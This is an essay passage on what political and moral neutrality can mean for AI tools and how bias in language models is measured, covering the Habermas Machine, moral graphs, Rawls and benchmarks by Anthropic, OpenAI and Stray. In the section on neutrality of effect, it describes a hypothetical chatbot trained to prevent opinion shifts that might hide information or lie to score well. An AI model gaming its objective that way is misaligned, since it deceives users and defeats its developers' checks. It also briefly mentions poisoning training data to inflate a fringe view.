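Christopher Summerfield, one of the system's designers, told Positive News in *AI mediation tool could help people find common ground* that keeping people apart lets them state private beliefs without trying to look clever or win. But he and his colleagues accept that it also loses the trust and empathy that can develop when people meet. The sister and brother, for example, could both approve a statement on assisted dying and still be angry with each other. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* makes this loss its main criticism and argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic discussion.

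### The moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) look for agreement about values instead of a joint statement, in order to decide how AI systems should behave. They distinguish values from preferences, goals and norms, so a view such as "abortion should be illegal" is not yet a value in their sense.

A language model asks someone how an AI should answer a difficult request, such as one for advice about an abortion, and then asks what matters to them in choosing that answer. It turns the reply into a short description called a values card. One card might be about helping the woman decide without pressure, and another about making sure she has people who will support her. Participants then compare two cards and say which value is wiser in that situation. Each judgement becomes an arrow from one card to the wiser one, and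 the cards and arrows together form the moral graph.

The method handles a problem that a fixed ranking of values could not. Someone can judge that respecting a patient's choice is wiser when the patient has thought about death for months, and that protecting her is wiser when she has just received a diagnosis. These judgements don't conflict because each arrow belongs to a context.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions, including the one about abortion advice. They found that 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the graph was fair. These results are impressive for such divisive questions, but they are people's own ratings and would mean more alongside ratings of a simpler method, such as a vote on possible answers. People may also find it easier to agree on how to advise a frightened woman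 than on what the law should allow, since two opponents could both put kindness at the top of the graph and still vote differently.

Asking people which value is "wiser" also requires them to rank each other's values. If most participants think that respecting choice is wiser than obeying a religious teaching, an AI guided by the graph could apply that judgement to believers who reject it. Critics of Delphi also worried about turning common opinion into moral guidance. But the graph keeps the less popular cards and shows how people compared them, so readers can see more of the disagreement than a single verdict would show.

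### Is common ground the right aim?

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues rejected convergence as CONSIDER's aim because they think some moral disputes have no principled middle. But a statement that a whole group endorses needn't be halfway between two opinions. In a comment on Cullen and DiBella's article, the philosopher Patrick Lin asked whether an AI could tell when a dispute has no reasonable common ground, or would treat every position as legitimate. One of his examples was the claim that everyone in some group is subhuman, and compromising with that claim would be worse than continuing to disagree.

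The critic Volpe argues that the system also misreads Habermas. As *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports the objection, Habermas did not say that discussion should be structured to reach consensus, and optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out their views together. If Volpe is right, the number of people who endorse a statement is a poor measure of whether they deliberated well.

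The designers reply that common ground doesn't require everyone to hold the same view. In the 2024 article they wrote that a statement can include a wide range of opinions, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. Tessler and colleagues added in 2026 that a statement could list what the group agrees on and then where it still disagrees. For the sister and brother, it might include their agreement that nobody should ask to die for lack of good palliative care, and their disagreement about whether the law should help a patient whose pain remains. Both could sign this without giving anything up, and they would see what they still had to argue about.

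This is a good answer to the claim that there must be a middle. It is less reassuring about minorities, because the voting rule doesn't require the statement to record their remaining objections. Suppose three members of a group support assisted dying and two oppose it. Statement X recommends a law with safeguards, Y describes the agreement and disagreement above, and Z recommends keeping the ban.

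| Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three supporters | X | Y | Z |
| Two opponents | Z | Y | X |

X beats both Y and Z by three votes to two, so it wins under the Schulze method, even though two of the five people rank it last and nobody ranks Y last. In practice, the choice will rarely be this stark, because the machine writes candidate statements to attract the whole group. But a majority that agrees on its favourite can always outvote a minority, so minorities depend mainly on which statements the machine writes.

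The critiques are meant to help with this. The opponents could write that X ignores pressure on disabled people, and the first model would use this when writing new candidates. The second model would also consider the critiques when predicting the votes. To measure the effect, the researchers used software to place each text on a scale from "agree" to "disagree". People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. In the statements revised after the critiques, the weight rose to 0.36, which is more than the minority's share of the group.

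However, this measures a statement's position, not the reasons it contains. A statement could move towards the middle by becoming vaguer and still leave out the point about disabled people. Members' opinions also moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority, with the majority's share of the group growing in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority's in 20% to 26%. Some members who joined the majority may have heard a better argument and others may have given way, but the group agreement score rises in both cases.

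The builder could change the voting rule. An earlier version of the system tried several, including one based only on the least satisfied member, which would probably choose Y in the example. Tessler and colleagues point out that such rules assume people's dissatisfaction can be compared and reward those who exaggerate it. Under Jonathan Stray's maximum equal approval, a test of neutrality, the system would instead choose the answer that an equal share of each side calls fair to its view, with that share as large as possible. Each rule gives dissenters a different amount of power, so choosing one is a moral decision.

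A simpler safeguard would be to publish the minority's main objection beside the statement, in the minority's own words. The brother could then sign the sentence about palliative care without letting a minister cite his signature as consent to the law.

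## What neutrality can mean

Any voting rule for a joint statement gives some members more influence than another rule would. The builder could still call the system neutral because it applies one rule to everybody, while a critic who saw opinions drifting towards the majority could call it biased. Both could be right, because "neutral" has at least four meanings here. Political philosophers worked most of them out while arguing about whether governments can be neutral between ways of life:

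- Neutrality of aim means not trying to favour any view.
- Neutrality of procedure means treating all positions by the same rules, whatever conclusions people then reach.
- Neutrality of justification means relying on no contested moral premise.
- Neutrality of effect means leaving the distribution of people's opinions unchanged.

### One answer about abortion

Suppose a chatbot's builder doesn't want to influence the debate over abortion. The builder tells the chatbot to answer every disputed moral question with a paragraph of equal length for each side and a closing sentence that leaves the decision to the individual. Someone then asks it whether abortion should be legal. The chatbot replies that supporters of legal abortion think a woman has the right to decide what happens in her body, and that bans drive some women to dangerous procedures. It says opponents think a foetus is a human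 being with the same right to life as anyone else. It ends by saying, "Thoughtful people disagree, so this is a personal decision for each woman to make."

Suppose also that 1,000 people read this answer, and that the number who want abortion to be legal rises from 600 to 630.

| Kind of neutrality | Does the answer pass? | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Yes. The builder was not trying to favour a side. | Read the builder's instructions and internal records. |
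| Procedure | Yes. Every disputed question gets the same form of answer. | Ask about other issues and compare the answers. |
| Justification | No. The closing sentence relies on a contested moral premise. | Write out the hidden premises. |
| Effect | No. Support for legal abortion rose. | Survey readers before and after, alongside people who read something else. |

The step from disagreement to individual choice in the closing sentence depends on the premise that individuals should decide for themselves whenever thoughtful people disagree about whether an act is wrong. Opponents of abortion reject that premise because they believe another person's life is at stake. The builder could easily have missed this, because the same sentence would do little harm at the end of an answer about whether it is selfish not to have children.

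Deleting the sentence would mostly solve the problem of justification, but the answer might still change the opinions of, for example, readers who had never thought about dangerous procedures. The builder's good intentions are also hard to verify. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that nobody can fully discern a decision-maker's intent, and that an action's consequences are uncertain too.

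A chatbot could refuse to answer, but Fisher and colleagues argue that doing nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. A refusal can also keep people from learning their rights.

### Why a tool should not try to leave opinions unchanged

A system that is neutral in effect leaves everyone's opinions where they were. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues that such a system would be harmful, though this standard may seem the safest because nobody could accuse the system of interfering in politics. A developer could build one by having a chatbot talk to many voters, measuring how far their voting intentions shifted, and adjusting the chatbot until the shift disappeared. This training would penalise every change of mind, including those that came from learning something relevant, so the chatbot might hide important information, argue against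 the user or lie to score well.

Stray compares this with a known problem in robotics, where a robot penalised for any change to its surroundings may learn to stop people from changing them too. He concludes that a shift in opinion isn't evidence of bias unless we know what caused it. The shift may be desirable if better arguments produced it, but not if it came from leaving out a key perspective.

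The argument is strongest against a system trained to keep each person's opinion fixed. Neutrality of effect concerns only the overall distribution, which can stay the same while individuals change their minds in both directions. Suppose 600 of 1,000 readers support legal abortion and 400 oppose it, and 5% of each group switch sides. Thirty supporters become opponents and 20 opponents become supporters, so support falls to 590. To keep it at 600, the chatbot would have to change the minds of 7.5% of opponents but only 5% of supporters.

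A system with this goal could let people change their minds, but it would have to make the changes cancel out. If a careful new study found that safeguards for assisted dying often failed, some supporters would have good reason to change sides and opponents would not. The system could keep the number of people on each side the same only by leaving out the study or by using worse arguments to persuade some opponents to switch. A narrower form of Stray's objection therefore still holds.

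The distinction between good and bad persuasion is harder to apply to moral questions. A reader who comes to support legal abortion after reading about dangerous procedures may have recognised an important reason, or may have reacted to a vivid image. We can't tell which by checking whether her conclusion is correct, because people disagree about that conclusion. A shift to one side is still a useful warning that the AI's answer may have left out an argument or stated it badly.

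Builders can also require that features other than reasons have no effect on readers' opinions. If swapping the two paragraphs changes how many readers support legal abortion, the order is influencing their opinions, since the arguments are the same. Stray's objection doesn't apply to this narrower standard, because a chatbot can meet it without hiding anything.

Scale is also a worry, because a teacher who changes pupils' minds affects one class, whereas a popular chatbot could move millions of people in the same direction and spread any mistake in its arguments just as widely. One remedy Fisher and colleagues list is "neutrality through diversity", in which people could use many systems with different leanings. Stray thinks this alone is not enough, because it can steer people into bubbles that suit their existing views.

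### Rawls, Raz and Mouffe

If a tool will affect opinions anyway, its builder needs an account of which influences are fair. John Rawls offered one for citizens who will never agree about religion or morality but have to live under the same laws. He described one sense of neutrality in which a government must not set out to advance any one "comprehensive doctrine", his term for a person's overall view of life and of right and wrong. He did not expect neutrality of effect, because any constitution makes some ways of life easier to sustain than others.

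Rawls also asked citizens to give one another "public reasons", which draw on political values they can share. A legislator who wants to ban assisted dying because life belongs to God should also be able to support the ban with a reason such as the protection of vulnerable patients. Edenberg (2025) explains in *Disagreement, Public Reason, and Epistemic Abstinence* that this duty applies when people in the public political forum justify the government's use of coercive power on constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice.

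A builder who used public reason to filter arguments would take it too far, because Rawls's rule limits how citizens justify laws to one another, not what they may consider in private. If the brother opposes assisted dying on religious grounds, a map without religious arguments would misrepresent his view and could lead his sister to answer an objection he doesn't have.

Rawls also wanted his theory to do without the concept of truth. He offered it as a set of principles that reasonable people could accept from different starting points, and left them to decide whether it was true. In 1990 the legal philosopher Joseph Raz objected that nobody can recommend a theory of justice while leaving open whether it is true (quoted in Siscoe and Schaefer, *Incoherent but Reasonable*). Anyone who recommends a theory because it secures stability and unity is claiming that justice depends on those values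 and that the theory is sound because it achieves them. "There can be no justice without truth," he wrote. David Estlund asked why acceptance by reasonable people should matter when acceptance by redheads doesn't.

In defending Rawls, Siscoe and Schaefer argue that reasonable people, in his sense, are those who will cooperate on fair terms and tolerate other views because they recognise how hard the underlying questions are. Such people don't need to share a theory of truth, and some might think that claims about justice are neither true nor false. Political agreement doesn't require them to accept that the shared principles are true.

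When a user asks whether abortion is wrong, an AI tool can follow Rawls and decline to say, without implying that there is no correct answer. Raz's criticism is harder to avoid when the builder explains why the tool presents both sides. If the reason is that both sides should be able to trust the tool, the builder is claiming that their trust is worth having.

The tool can also take sides by telling users what to conclude from disagreement. Edenberg describes two people, both good at arithmetic, who get different totals for a restaurant bill and should both become less confident. "Conciliatory" philosophers extend this to other disagreements between equally capable and informed people. "Steadfast" philosophers think people may be justified in staying as confident as before in some disagreements, such as those about morality. A chatbot that told the sister to be less certain because thoughtful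 people disagree with her would be siding with the conciliatory view. Edenberg argues that followers of Rawls should take no position on how such disagreement affects citizens' beliefs.

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe doubts that opponents need rational common ground. Her "agonistic" theory of democracy, as Stray summarises it, assumes that factions have incompatible values and goals, and says they should treat one another as adversaries to compete with, not enemies to destroy. Excluding a faction doesn't remove the conflict it represents, and may turn politics into a struggle for raw power. In this view, a joint statement on abortion could do harm by making a real conflict look smaller than it is.

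Mouffe still draws a boundary. The people she calls adversaries all accept liberty and equality as principles and fight over what those principles mean, so a movement that rejects equality altogether is not a legitimate adversary. She differs from Rawls mainly in treating that boundary as a political decision instead of something that reasonable people can derive. A developer who agreed with her would have to take responsibility for whom the tool excludes and could not present the choice as a requirement of reason.

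### How editors, mediators and teachers practise neutrality

Wikipedia's editors write about abortion for readers on every side, under a policy called the neutral point of view. In the version Stray quotes, the practical test is whether the major participants in a dispute could agree that the text presents their views accurately and as completely as the context permits, even if they still disagree with one another. Editors also attribute disputed judgements, so they may write that the Catholic Church considers abortion gravely wrong, but not that abortion is gravely wrong. They give each view space according to its prominence in reliable published sources. This helps to keep out fringe claims, but it gives considerable influence to whoever decides which sources are reliable, and people who disagree about assisted dying often disagree about which sources to trust.

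Detachment is less useful to mediators, because both parties need to trust them. Stray quotes an experienced mediator who prefers "multi-partiality" to impartiality. A multi-partial mediator tries to favour everyone equally rather than favour nobody, and takes each person's account of events seriously without having to believe that the accounts are equally accurate. For the chatbot answer, this would mean helping each side make its case as well as possible, not just giving each a paragraph of the same length.

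The practice is harder to copy when only one person is present. In mediation, someone who feels neglected can say so. If the sister talks to a chatbot alone, its attempt to validate each party may end up validating only her, which would be sycophancy. Her brother's side needs some other protection, such as having people who share his view check how the tool presents it.

The British educationist Lawrence Stenhouse developed another approach in the Humanities Curriculum Project, which he began directing in 1967. It was meant for older secondary school pupils and covered subjects such as war, poverty and relations between the sexes. Stenhouse thought teachers should discuss controversial issues but should not promote their own opinions, because they had too much authority over pupils. The teacher therefore acted as a neutral chairman, leading a discussion of documents, pictures and literary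 extracts. The discussion was meant to protect differences of opinion rather than produce agreement.

The chairman was still responsible for the quality of the discussion. As chairman, a teacher could ask what evidence supported a pupil's claim, or bring in a document expressing a view nobody in the room held. Stenhouse didn't regard this role as neutral about everything, since it favoured reasoned argument and tolerance. It demanded much more of the teacher than values clarification did.

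The philosopher Mary Warnock objected in the 1970s that pupils need to see someone draw a conclusion from evidence and defend it, and that a teacher acting as a neutral chairman never does this. An AI tool could partly meet her objection by showing how a supporter and an opponent of assisted dying each draw a conclusion from the same evidence and defend it, without revealing which side the tool's builder agrees with.

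### Who counts as a side

All these practices depend on someone first identifying the sides. The abortion dispute has more than two, since many people would allow abortion early in pregnancy and ban it later, and others oppose it morally without wanting a ban. Stray thinks a position should be included if many people hold it, or perhaps if it has consequences for many people. He expects builders may be able to consider only three to five groups when they test an answer.

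In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) suggest choosing the groups with proportionally representative clustering. This method finds a fixed number of positions to represent the population, and guarantees representation to any group with similar views that makes up a large enough share of it. With 1,000 people and four positions, for example, the guarantee applies to groups of at least 250. Because representation depends on how many people share a view, the builder doesn't have to decide which arguments are good.

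But counting people can leave out those with the most at stake. Suppose 40 of the 1,000 have severe disabilities and think a law on assisted dying would pressure them. They are too few for the guarantee to cover, although their objection may be the most important one for everyone else to hear. Adding Stray's test of consequences would help, but the builder would then have to judge whose interests the law affects.

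The result also depends on which population the builder counts. Stray cites research in which language models gave different answers in Armenian and Azerbaijani about which country Nagorno-Karabakh belongs to. He thinks all users should get the same answer, but a count of opinion in Armenia would produce different sides from a count in Azerbaijan. People who want a fringe view included could also try to make it look more popular than it is, for example by planting text in the model's training data.

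### When balance misleads

Presenting two sides can suggest that both are credible when only one is. Stray uses the shape of the Earth as an example. He thinks it would be tiresome for a chatbot to hedge such a well-supported fact in every answer, but that it should include the best arguments for a flat Earth if the user believes in one. He hopes the user will find the arguments for a round Earth more convincing, and he thinks leaving out the user's own view would be disrespectful.

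Teachers face the same choice, and the philosopher of education Michael Hand defended a rule for it in 2008. Under his "epistemic criterion", which he took from Robert Dearden, teachers should treat a question as controversial only if people can hold contrary views on it without being contrary to reason. Otherwise they should teach the justified answer as correct, because presenting a settled question as open misleads pupils about the evidence. Hand rejected a "behavioural" criterion, which treats a question as controversial whenever enough people disagree about it. That rule would let a determined group keep any question open just by continuing to dispute it.

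Hand applied his criterion to moral questions as well as factual ones. He argued that schools should not teach the morality of homosexuality as controversial, because the arguments that it is wrong fail, even though many people accepted them. Assisted dying looks different, since informed people can defend either side without making an obvious mistake in reasoning.

Critics have questioned whether teachers should rely on this rule. Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy (2015) give more weight to whether a policy question is actively debated in public, partly because schools prepare pupils to take part in that debate. Bryan Warnick and D. Spencer Smith (2014) propose "soft-directive" teaching, in which a teacher argues for a conclusion but makes clear that pupils may reach a different one. People also disagree about what is contrary to reason. A religious parent could accept Hand's rule but deny that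 it supports his conclusion about homosexuality.

The problem is worse for an AI tool that withholds verdicts. To apply Hand's criterion to moral questions, its builder would have to judge which positions are defensible, which is close to the judgement the tool leaves to its users. Counting opinions, as Stray and colleagues propose, avoids that judgement but resembles the behavioural criterion Hand rejected.

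A tool could reduce the difficulty by treating each premise separately. It could state that Oregon's assisted dying law is limited to terminally ill people, because anyone can read the law, without saying whether a patient who fears being a burden is choosing freely. Hand's criterion would then apply to the facts, and the main moral question would stay open. Stray and colleagues warn that facts and values are hard to separate, partly because people's values affect which sources they trust. They expect answers that both sides approve of to tend to be accurate, because people would object to misleading arguments from the other side, but they leave testing this to future research.

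### Positions that deny people's equal standing

Some positions with many supporters deny that certain people are equal to others. Suppose a user asks whether members of an ethnic minority should be allowed to vote, in a country where a third of the population thinks they should not. A balanced answer would present citizens' equal standing as one side of a debate, including to users who belong to that minority.

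Rawls's account of reasonable people excludes those who won't cooperate with others as equals, so he would not require the country's institutions to accommodate this view. Stray would be much slower to exclude it. He bases fairness on the equal dignity of the people who hold opinions, not on the merits of the opinions. Stray and colleagues add that a dangerous idea with enough supporters to cause a recognisable controversy is more than a fringe position, and that suppressing it is probably unwise. They accept that some positions, such as incitement to imminent violence, are beyond the limit.

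One objection to neutrality is that treating unequal groups equally preserves the inequality. One reply is that less powerful groups are often minorities, and giving both sides equal weight gives a minority more influence than its numbers would. This reply fails where the powerful group is the smaller one, as white South Africans were under apartheid. Two other replies are that favouring one side could drive the other away from a shared source of information, and that people often dispute which side has more power. It is hard to tell who has more power in some conflicts, but it isn't hard when one group wants to take away another's vote.

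*DeliberationBench* (2026), a benchmark for how language models influence users' views, includes competing proposals for which perspectives chatbots should present. One would have chatbots explain the trade-offs on a topic using perspectives from the user's national organisations, regardless of those organisations' human rights records. Another would leave out perspectives that conflict with fundamental human rights or marginalise some groups.

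A rule against positions that deny equal standing seems right for the question about voting, but a builder can't apply it to abortion without taking a side. Opponents of abortion say that legal abortion denies a foetus's equal standing, and supporters of legal abortion say that a ban denies women theirs. The rule works only where people already agree about who has equal standing. In the voting case, a chatbot could still explain what the third of the population believes and why, so that users understand the conflict, without presenting disenfranchisement as one of two reasonable options.

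Some users will consider even a balanced answer unfair. In a large survey by Stray and colleagues, abortion was one of the issues on which people's approval dropped most when an answer was balanced rather than written from their own side. Among conservatives, the drop was 26%. The researchers attribute such large drops to people objecting to the other side being included at all. That objection is understandable from someone who believes the other side is defending the killing of children.

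### The charge of hidden liberalism

A more general criticism is that valuing open debate and individual choice is itself a liberal moral outlook. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues concede that CONSIDER's norms come from a liberal tradition of individual autonomy and open debate, and that CONSIDER may be counterproductive where people think differently about disagreement, moral authority or the relation between individual and collective reasoning. Fisher and colleagues make a similar point about neutrality in general, which they say affirms values such as tolerance and civility.

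A devout woman may believe that her church has the authority to settle whether abortion is wrong. If an AI tool asks what she values and then argues against her answer, it treats her obedience as a personal preference that she should be able to defend on her own. A family may believe that its elders should decide together about a dying parent's care, so discussing it privately with a chatbot could seem disloyal. The woman and the family have thought about morality, but they disagree with the tool's builder about who should do the moral reasoning.

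Philosophers have argued about a similar charge against liberal governments. In *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, Rawls (1988) tried to answer the suspicion that his theory was "arbitrarily biased in favor of individualism". Mang (2013) notes in *Liberal Neutrality and Moderate Perfectionism* that many defenders of state neutrality base it on respect for persons. Respect for persons is itself a moral value. Patten wrote in *Liberal Neutrality* that even liberal philosophers were quickly moving toward a consensus against state neutrality. Some of its opponents are perfectionists, who believe that certain activities and relationships are good in themselves, whether or not anyone wants them. A perfectionist could object that a tool for clarifying users' values teaches them to look for the good in their own preferences.

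The best reply is to admit the commitment and keep it small. Raz wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", so a tool that can't be completely neutral can still be more neutral than another. A tool's builder could tell users at the start that the tool assumes they are entitled to make up their own minds and may benefit from hearing objections. The commitment stays small if the tool doesn't use it to answer the moral question. The chatbot in the abortion example did use it that way when it moved from the user's freedom to form an opinion to each woman's freedom to have an abortion.

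The tool could also treat deference as a position people can hold for reasons. It could help the devout woman learn what her church teaches and why, and present objections only after asking whether she wants to hear them. It should not score her lower for relying on an authority. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues would also involve people from different communities in the design, which could reveal assumptions a builder has missed.

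This reply works best for a tool that people choose to use, because anyone who rejects its stated assumptions can stop using it. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also suggest building the same abilities into general AI assistants, which would switch to structured disagreement when a moral dispute came up in ordinary conversation. The devout woman might then meet this method while asking for help with a letter to her daughter, so the assistant should ask before it starts to argue with her.

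## How neutrality is measured in language models

Although a tool can't be completely neutral, its builders still need to know how far it leans and in which direction. Researchers and AI companies mostly measure this in four ways. They give the model a political questionnaire, ask it to do the same task for opposing sides, ask people of different parties whether its answers are slanted, or ask people on each side of an issue whether they approve of its answers. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

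### Political questionnaires

The simplest method is to give the model a political quiz written for people. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable* describes giving chatbots two such quizzes. The Political Compass Test places them on two axes, from economic left to right and from libertarian to authoritarian, and Pew Research's Political Typology Quiz compares them with the wider population. The tester enters each question, records the option the model picks, and scores the answers the same way as a person's. In results from 2024 that Stray reproduces, models generally scored as left-libertarian.

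It isn't clear what a neutral score would be. Stray and colleagues point out that nobody has argued that the zero point of a political quiz is neutral, or that a model should match the spread of public opinion. A model that follows the evidence can also give answers that a test counts as partisan. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this objection to a Washington Post test of bias. There is ample evidence that tariffs tend to do harm, and most Republicans used to cite it, so a model sceptical of tariffs hasn't necessarily moved left.

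A score near the centre is also hard to interpret. A model that picked its answers at random would agree with about as many left-wing statements as right-wing ones, so it would score near the centre without holding moderate views. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of how stable these scores are, hypothesizes that the smallest models often score near the centre because they hardly respond to what the statements mean.

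Political quizzes are a limited test of neutrality because few people ask a chatbot to fill one in. A model that agrees with a quiz statement about abortion may still explain both sides well when someone asks for help thinking about the issue. The Manhattan Institute's *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* combines three such quizzes with other measures, including how warmly models write about politicians of each side, to cover more of what models do. It merges the results into one index, which makes models easy to compare but doesn't show which behaviour produced a model's score.

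### Asking the same favour for both sides

In a paired-prompt test, the tester asks the model for a persuasive essay in favour of assisted dying and, in a separate conversation, for one against it. Neither essay has to be balanced. The test measures neutrality of procedure, which here means writing both essays equally well.

The best documented test of neutrality is Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025). It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, which ask for essays, stories, jokes and assessments of evidence, among other things. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair of answers for even-handedness, meaning similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A pair would score badly if one side got three detailed paragraphs and the other got a few bullet points. The grader also recorded how often answers acknowledged opposing views and how often models refused.

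Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic regards the first four as about equal. The comparison between Claude and GPT-5 is less fair than it looks, because Claude ran with its usual system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation), which included a direction to be even-handed, while GPT-5 ran without a system prompt. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can make a noticeable difference.

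Claude Sonnet 4.5 was therefore grading itself and its competitors. As a check, Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample, and the two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time. In a similar exercise with human graders, agreement was only 85%. But two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders differed most over Llama 4, the lowest scorer. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the prompt asked. Claude's stricter standard seems right, since a polite non-answer doesn't help someone who wants to read the case against assisted dying. However, Llama's score of 66% depends partly on that standard.

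Independent researchers have built similar tests. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) pairs subjects with similar roles on opposite sides, such as Obama and Reagan, and asks the model to argue for and against each. It scores consistency of tone separately from consistency of help, so it can detect when a model writes two equally thorough essays, one warm and the other grudging. The result can depend on which subjects the tester chooses as counterparts. On assisted dying, a tester could pair "the right to die" with either "the sanctity of life" or "the protection of disabled people", and a model might treat both sides evenly in one pairing but not in the other.

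*Poli-Bias* (2026) applies the idea to conflicts between countries. Two models from the Qwen3.5 family rejected a scenario's premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3% and 14.2% of pairs, compared with at most 2.8% for the other models. When the researchers left out pairs with refusals or rejected premises, both models' bias scores fell substantially. A poor score can therefore mean that a model argues badly for one side or won't argue for it at all, and developers would need to fix these problems differently.

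Paired prompts don't measure whether the answers are good, so a model that writes two equally weak essays passes. When one side has much better evidence, a model can write equally strong essays only by weakening that side's essay or padding the other.

### Asking users whether an answer leans

Another approach is to let readers judge. Harrison (2025) describes research by Andrew Hall of Stanford's business school and two coauthors, in which users judged whether models' answers favoured Democrats or Republicans. Users overwhelmingly saw a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the prompt made many models' answers seem more neutral to users, who also trusted those answers more. The test of whether Sway's Guide took sides was similar.

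Readers can notice a loaded word or a missing argument that no grader was told to look for, but their own politics can affect their ratings. Many studies have replicated the hostile media effect, in which people with strong opinions on an issue see balanced coverage of it as biased against their side. Suppose Republicans rate a balanced answer as leaning one point towards the Democrats, and Democrats rate it as leaning one point towards the Republicans. With equal numbers of each, the average is zero, which is correct. With twice as many Republicans as Democrats, the same answer appears to lean a third of a point towards the Democrats.

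Researchers can deal with this by giving both parties equal weight. They can also look for people who think an answer favours their own side, since the hostile media effect would lead them to think it favours the other. Stray and colleagues point out another gap, that a refusal has no slant but doesn't help anyone.

### Maximum equal approval

Stray's February 2025 proposal groups people by their position on the issue instead of by party. For each possible answer to a question, researchers ask people on both sides whether it fairly includes their view, among others. Of the answers that both sides approve of equally, the best is the one with the highest approval. People can approve of an answer in this sense even if they would prefer one that argued only for their side.

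Suppose researchers test three answers on assisted dying:

| Answer | Supporters who approve | Opponents who approve | Gap | Lower of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 20% | 50 points | 20% |
| B | 45% | 45% | 0 points | 45% |
| C | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 50% |

B is best under strict equality because both sides approve of it at the same rate. C is best if the goal is to maximize the lower approval rate. C's approval rate is 15 points higher than B's among supporters and 5 points higher among opponents, so choosing B would make both sides worse off for the sake of equality. Philosophers raise the same complaint, called the levelling-down objection, against the view that it is better for everyone to be equally poor than for some to be richer than others.

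Stray wants an answer that both sides can trust, and more opponents of assisted dying approve of C than of B. An opponent might still prefer B, because if a popular chatbot pleased supporters a little more every time, she could reasonably suspect that it was biased toward them.

The formal definition that Stray and colleagues published in 2026 first discards any answer if another one gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. This removes B, because C gets more approval from both sides, but keeps A, because no other answer gets as much approval from supporters. The remaining answers form what economists call the Pareto frontier. From these, the definition selects the answer with the smallest |s₁(y) − s₂(y)|, where s₁(y) and s₂(y) are the two sides' approval of an answer y. The gap is 50 points for A and 10 for C, so the definition selects C, as does the rule about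 the lower rate.

The two rules can still pick different answers. Suppose the only answers are D, which 80% of one side and 50% of the other approve of, and E, with 45% and 55%. Neither answer has higher approval on both sides. E has the smaller gap, so one rule picks it, while the other picks D for its higher minimum. Choosing E over D would lose 35 points of approval on one side to gain 5 on the other, which is hard to defend. Stray and colleagues expect such cases to disappear if researchers test enough answers, because small changes in wording should produce an answer between D and E that both sides like equally, and both rules would then pick it. In their data, the choice of rule made little difference.

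The hostile media effect limits how much approval any answer can get. Stray suggests that on whether the war in Gaza is a genocide, even the best answer might satisfy only 20% of each side. The method can still find that answer if both sides are equally suspicious, but it has more trouble if one side is more suspicious. If 60% of supporters and 40% of opponents approve of a careful answer, and the gap exists only because opponents distrust AI, closing it would mean rewriting the answer in their favour. A campaign could exploit this by teaching its followers to call every answer unfair.

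### What Stray's group found

Stray and colleagues tested the definition with 7,434 Americans in a study published in May 2026. They chose 20 issues that depend on values, including abortion and gun control, and took ten questions about each, ranging in tone from neutral to angry, from Reddit posts. Five models answered every question in their default manner. GPT 5.4 also wrote one answer for each side and a balanced answer, which had a short paragraph per side and a closing sentence that acknowledged tradeoffs and reasonable disagreement. Each participant read one answer on each of four issues, without knowing which model had written it.

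The scores below are average levels of agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", from 0 (strong disagreement) to 1 (strong agreement), with 0.5 as the midpoint. A score of 0.68 doesn't mean that 68% of people approved. The last column gives the share of issues on which any other answer that scored higher with one side scored lower with the other.

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the Pareto frontier |
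|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% |
| GPT 5.4, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% |
| Grok 4.1, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% |
| Llama Maverick, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% |
| GPT 5.4, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% |

Grok's default answers are a real example of the pattern in answer B. They leaned least overall, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other answer could have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less. Their small average lean also combines leans in opposite directions, such as towards the liberal side on abortion and the conservative side on deportation. GPT's default answers leaned most but were on the frontier far more often than Grok's.

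The balanced answer received maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues, and no other answer did so on more than three. The two sides' approval of it was almost identical on average, so there was little sign that conservatives or liberals as a whole distrusted AI enough to distort the results. People preferred answers that took their own side, which scored about 0.75, but their approval of the balanced answer was less than 10% lower on average. When asked whether an answer was fair, they rated the balanced one at most 2% lower. This suggests that many people can distinguish the answer they want from one that treats them fairly, as Stray's original question requires.

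Participants still judged each answer on its own, and a reader can't object that an answer omits an argument she has never heard. An answer could leave out the views of disability organisations and still win high approval from people on both sides who don't know those views.

### OpenAI's test and the companies' rules on opinions

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) describes a test that grades answers individually rather than in pairs. The test has about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranges from charged liberal to charged conservative. One immigration question is about the border's role in security, while another begins by claiming that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions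 as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason.

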